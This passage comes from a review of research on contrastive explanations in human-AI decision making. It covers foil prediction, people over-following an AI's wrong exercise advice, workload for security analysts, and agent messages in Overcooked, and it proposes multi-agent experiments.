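Using people's own answers as the foil removes the need to guess it, but people who got these explanations did not learn significantly more than those who saw full explanations. They also felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI than people who saw the predicted foil. These results don't necessarily count against letting people name the foil, because people in the experiment committed to an answer and then read why it was worse, which is less pleasant than asking "why not resistance training?" out of curiosity.

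A predicted choice may also be the wrong foil for someone who asks a question after the event, because the system predicts what people would choose before they know the recommendation. When Besch and Gerstenberg tried to predict which foil people had in mind, a model based on what people thought could happen next did worse than one that treated all the options as equally likely. A system can use that kind of prediction to correct a common mistake, but interpreting a "why?" question requires information about what people think could have happened instead.

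### When the recommendation is wrong

The contrastive explanations did not help people notice bad advice. The AI was wrong on four of the 14 questions, and people followed its wrong recommendations more than half the time, whichever explanation they read. On those four questions, people with AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

The design made the AI's mistakes hard to spot. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that ordinary people were most likely to choose by mistake, and the foil was their next most likely mistake. People therefore compared two wrong answers, and the explanation gave them a reason to pick one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing cases in which the foil is better than the recommendation. Without such cases, we don't know whether people weigh the two options or just accept the one the explanation supports.

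People's scores on the final questions, which measured what they had learned, were unrelated to how competent they felt and very slightly lower among those who enjoyed the task more. People who felt more connected to the AI, on a measure that included trust, made better decisions with its help (r = 0.26) but also followed more of its wrong recommendations (r = 0.22). The higher trust that Winikoff found with contrastive explanations could therefore help or harm, depending on how often the agent is right.

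The benefit also varied between people. Participants filled in a questionnaire about how willing they were to consider evidence against their own views. Among those who saw the predicted foil, high scorers answered 52% of the final questions correctly, compared with 42% for low scorers. People who are less inclined to weigh alternatives may benefit less from an explanation that presents one.

### Workload and time pressure

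The exercise task had no deadline, and mental demand did not differ significantly between the groups. In other settings, people may not have time to compare alternatives. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) tested four kinds of explanation for cybersecurity analysts, who have to judge quickly which alerts matter. Counterfactual explanations made the analysts more accurate but slower, because they had to read more and adjust sliders. The analysts also reported a higher workload with counterfactual explanations than with plain-language explanations (p = 0.01) or confidence scores alone (p < 0.001). They were fastest with plain-language explanations, but novices tended to trust these too much. A hybrid format caused less workload than the counterfactual explanations, so it may be a reasonable compromise.

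In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), people learned with several AI tools, one of which used contrastive quizzes. The researchers concluded that people found the effort of the quizzes useful rather than exhausting. That makes sense for someone who set out to learn, but an analyst with a queue of alerts may feel differently.

People have the least time to take in an explanation when they have to act together with the agent. In the cooking game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and have to fetch ingredients, cook soup and serve it without getting in each other's way. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played four sessions with a trained agent. One of the agent's policies chooses a small task, such as picking up an onion, and a second policy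 carries it out. One group read messages about the agent's current task, another heard them, and a third got no messages.

The messages had no significant effect on performance. People who got them seemed to improve somewhat faster, but this was only a trend, and groups of about 13 are too small to detect a modest benefit. The clearest result was that spoken messages significantly weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent, while written ones did not. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that a voice leads people to expect a real partner, which this agent can't be because it only reacts to the current situation.

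In a pilot test, people could not keep up with a message at every step, so the researchers sent messages only at moments that mattered for coordination. They also describe an earlier Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues, in which novices did better when the agent reported what it was doing but not when it displayed its whole decision tree. Experts did worse with explanations, presumably because reading them interrupted their play. The right length for an explanation may therefore depend on how much the person already knows and how much time they have.

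These messages told the player what the agent was doing, but not why it was fetching an onion instead of a plate, so none of them were contrastive. The Overcooked agent picks its task again at every step and keeps no record of the alternatives it considered, so a faithful contrastive explanation would need a separate calculation. The situation might also change before the player had time to read it. Contrastive messages might work better during a break, or only when the agent does something its partner didn't expect.

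### From one agent to several

The experiments that most directly tested the contrast or the foil had no group of agents whose decisions depended on each other. The maze had one moving player, and the exercise task had one adviser and one fictional person. The grid contained a monster and the motorway contained other cars, but participants only judged the agent. In Overcooked, a person and an agent had to coordinate, but the experiment did not use contrastive explanations.

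Some of the findings should carry over because they concern the person more than the task. People's preferences will probably remain a poor guide to what they have learned, as they were in the driving experiment on who had broken the rules. Remembering a contrast is also likely to be harder with several agents. Alice's rule fitted into three short sentences, but a foil in Diplomacy can involve a whole set of orders and six rivals who may react to it on the next turn. The person has to remember all this or see it on the screen.

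Predicting a person's mistake may be harder in multi-agent settings. The best exercise for Natalie doesn't depend on what anyone else chooses, so the system can attribute the mistake to the weights people give to different goals. With several agents, a person can have the right priorities and still be wrong about what the others will do. For example, a passenger might wonder why an automated car changed lanes instead of staying where it was. A system might correctly predict that he would have stayed, and explain that changing lanes was safer. But if he thinks the merging driver would certainly have yielded, he already knows that a collision is worse than a short delay, and he needs to hear that the driver might not have yielded. To find that reason, the system has to predict what he expects the other driver to do, as well as what he would do himself.

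Skills may also last less well in multi-agent settings. Advice about exercise remains useful for the next person with the same goals, but what someone learns about one opponent may be wrong for another, or for the same opponent after it adapts. A test of retained skill should therefore include partners or opponents that people haven't met before.

A test of whether contrastive explanations help people decide could use the game from *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), in which players got advice from one AI on defence and another on attack, and had 30 seconds for each decision. Some players could get contrastive explanations and others full explanations of the same length, and each adviser could make a few wrong recommendations. The researchers could then remove the advisers and see which players still played well.
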